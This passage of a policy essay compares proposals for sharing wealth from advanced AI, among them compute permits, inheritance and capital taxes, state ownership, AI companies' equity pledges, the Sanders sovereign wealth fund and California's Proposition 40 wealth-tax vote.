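Other writers would tax the use of AI models, often by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Growiec and colleagues argue that this would work only for a while. Companies can copy software almost for free, so once AI can do everything, the chips and robots that run it would be scarce, and their owners would collect nearly all the income. This result comes from a theoretical model, and it would not hold if one company kept an AI model that nobody else could match.

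The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the world's production of robots and computing power and auctioning permits to build them. Governments would pay the proceeds to every citizen as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues think the permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies pay before they build. The same few owners would still hold the machines, much as they would under a capital tax that pays for a basic income.

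### Heirs, compulsory spending and computing power

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than a tax on the living. The policy answers the objection that some children start life with far more than others, and many people think inherited fortunes are the hardest to justify. But the tax leaves a fortune untouched while its owner is alive, which could be a very long time if AI helps people live longer.

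A minimum spending rule would require rich individuals to spend a minimum amount each year, as American foundations already must. A strict enough rule would stop their fortunes from growing. In the hundred-person example, where Ada owns 9,900 units that return 20%, a rule that made her spend the whole return would keep her fortune at its present size. She would then consume 1,980 units a year when she might otherwise have consumed five, which would greatly widen the gap in living standards. Unless the law excluded political spending, she could also meet the requirement by paying for campaigns. Trammell and Patel note that some owners might choose spending that is close to investment, such as research. The rule suits someone whose only worry is that a few families will eventually own everything.

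A government could also give everyone the same amount of computing power, or an AI agent of the same quality. If people could sell their allowance, it would work like a basic income. If they couldn't, it would help them learn, start a business or check what officials told them. This partly answers the objections about unequal opportunity and biased advice. But political influence depends on how much people have relative to others, so giving every citizen one agent would barely reduce the advantage of a rich person who can hire ten thousand. Free agents also wouldn't protect anyone if the company that supplied them had biased them all.

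### When the state owns everything

Trammell and Patel remark that if spreading ownership doesn't matter, a society might as well have the state own all its capital, earn the higher returns that come with size, and share the income equally. In the imaginary country, everyone would get $99,500 and the Gini coefficient would be zero. This would not require central planning, because AI managers could run competing state-owned companies. People would decide what to buy and how to vote, but not what to produce.

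Such a country would have no private fortunes that could be used to buy influence, and no income gap to regret. But whoever controlled the government would control everyone's income. No citizen could pay for a newspaper or an opposition party without money from the state. The government would not need workers or taxpayers, so only elections, courts and the habits of officials would restrain it. Its citizens would be in a worse position than Hadshar's contented voters, who at least live among rival companies.

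State ownership answers the intrinsic objection better than any other policy here, but it may be the worst answer to the relational objection. Lovett thinks elections can make political power acceptable, so someone who agrees with him and trusts elections to survive could accept state ownership. Anyone who doubts that elections would survive should prefer equal shares in each person's own name, with a vote attached to each share.

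The table assumes that each policy works as its supporters intend. All the payments would also relieve poverty, which is a separate matter.

| Policy | Instrumental | Intrinsic | Process | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Political capture continues | Narrows the income gap | Yes, if high enough | Frees people from employers, but not from the state |
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | Less private money for politics | Narrows income and wealth gaps | Yes, if large enough | Better, if shares carry votes |
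| Public wealth fund | Less private money for politics | Narrows income gap | Yes, if large enough | Depends on who controls the fund |
| Flat consumption tax, paid back equally | Political capture continues | Narrows gap in living standards | Only if the rich spend a lot | Hardly |
| Progressive capital tax | Yes, if capital can't leave | Narrows income and wealth gaps | Yes, unless slower growth costs the poor more | Reduces the power of the rich |
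| Inheritance tax | Fairer start for children | Only once owners die | Inherited fortunes only | Only once owners die |
| Minimum spending rule | Limits fortunes, but may pay for politics | May widen gap in living standards | No | Slightly |
| Equal computing power | Helps with opportunity | Hardly | Hardly | Only if the rich can't buy much more |
| State ownership of all capital | Ends capture by private wealth | Yes | Yes, if payments are equal | Officials stand above everyone else |

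### What AI companies offered in 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify who would pay for the fund. In July, Sam Altman proposed giving 5% of OpenAI's own equity to an American fund, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1% to 5%.

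*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion, which makes a 5% stake worth $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that annually, every American would get about $6 a year. The stake would have to become thousands of times more valuable before it could replace anyone's wages. Even if other companies matched the offer, these stakes alone would answer hardly any objection to inequality.

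In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), the journalist and scholar Ethan Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned shares in a company would lose money by regulating it strictly, so a small public stake could make political capture worse. That risk is smaller if the fund holds shares in the whole economy, because strict rules for one company would then barely affect the fund's returns.

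Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for a basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains, if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds public funds and shared equity as possibilities if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, but says the company is less certain about what to do in that case. Waiting until then would make these policies harder to adopt, because the shares will be expensive, their owners will have more to lose, and workers will have less power to demand a share of the wealth.

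Founders have also promised to give their money away. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If Ada gave away 80% of her fortune in equal parts, she would have 1,980 units and the others about 81 each, so she would have 24 times as much as each of them instead of 9,800 times. For objections about living standards, that is a large improvement. But donors usually choose causes rather than pay everyone equally, and a founder who gives shares to a foundation may still influence how it votes. The pledges also cover only what the founders own, and other investors hold much of these companies.

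### What governments proposed

The most far-reaching proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders in June. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares. A 5% annual dividend would initially give every American just over $1,000 a year. Paying everyone $50,000 a year would take a fund nearly fifty times as large, so the plan would replace wages only if the companies grew enormously. A fund that owned half of the shares would also lose half of any fall in their value, and its dividends would shrink, although Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses.

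A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half of the votes, they could block any decision. The legal scholars who devised the tax, writing for the LPE Project, see this power as much of its purpose, because it would make the public "owners with a voice" inside the companies. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* treats the commission's reach as a concern. Commissioners chosen by elected politicians are more accountable to the public than a founder is, but a president who captured the commission would gain influence over every leading AI company at once. Giving each citizen shares that pay the same dividend and that they could vote themselves would avoid this, though most small shareholders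 don't vote.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, warns that government directors would have perverse incentives. It also notes that the tax would apply to firms with gross receipts above $200 million, which probably includes many besides the industry's leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

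President Trump, who had already taken public stakes in Intel and IBM, also showed interest in stakes in AI companies, but Stan reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for taking them. One idea officials discussed, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, was to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the government's investment accounts for children. That would be close to universal basic capital for one generation. By July the White House had published no details.

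Other governments have bought stakes for different reasons. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support its own AI companies and rely less on foreign ones. The Chinese government has invested in AI firms for more than a decade, often in return for a say in their decisions. Neither gives citizens an equal dividend, so both are closer to public control than to sharing wealth.

### What voters decided

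In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). In November, Californians voted on a much milder measure, Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, mostly to pay for health care. It lost by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

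The tax would have done more to help underfunded hospitals than to reduce the concentration of wealth. A fortune earning 6% a year would have recovered from it within a year, so it would hardly have changed the distribution of wealth. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, while the California Budget & Policy Center expected tens of billions, and some later loss of income tax if billionaires left.

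Opponents of the tax fought it as though much more were at stake, spending over ten times as much as its supporters. Their donors included the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Each dollar they spent saved billionaires about $265 if the tax would have raised $100 billion, or about $80 if it would have raised $30 billion. This case fits well with Freiman's warning that higher taxes give the rich a stronger motive to buy influence.

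It is harder to say whether the money decided the result. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, and voters may have believed that billionaires would leave. But ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that taxes on high incomes did well the same year. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado's adopted higher rates for higher incomes, and California's extended a tax on incomes above $371,000. Campaigners spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures. This is moderate evidence that taxing what the rich own is politically harder than taxing what they earn, at least when the tax targets the people who can best afford to fight it.

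Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets. Voters could overturn the ban but legislators can't, and the union plans to try again in 2028. While the ban stands, California, where many of the AI fortunes are growing, can still tax their owners' incomes to pay for a basic income, but it can't tax their shares.
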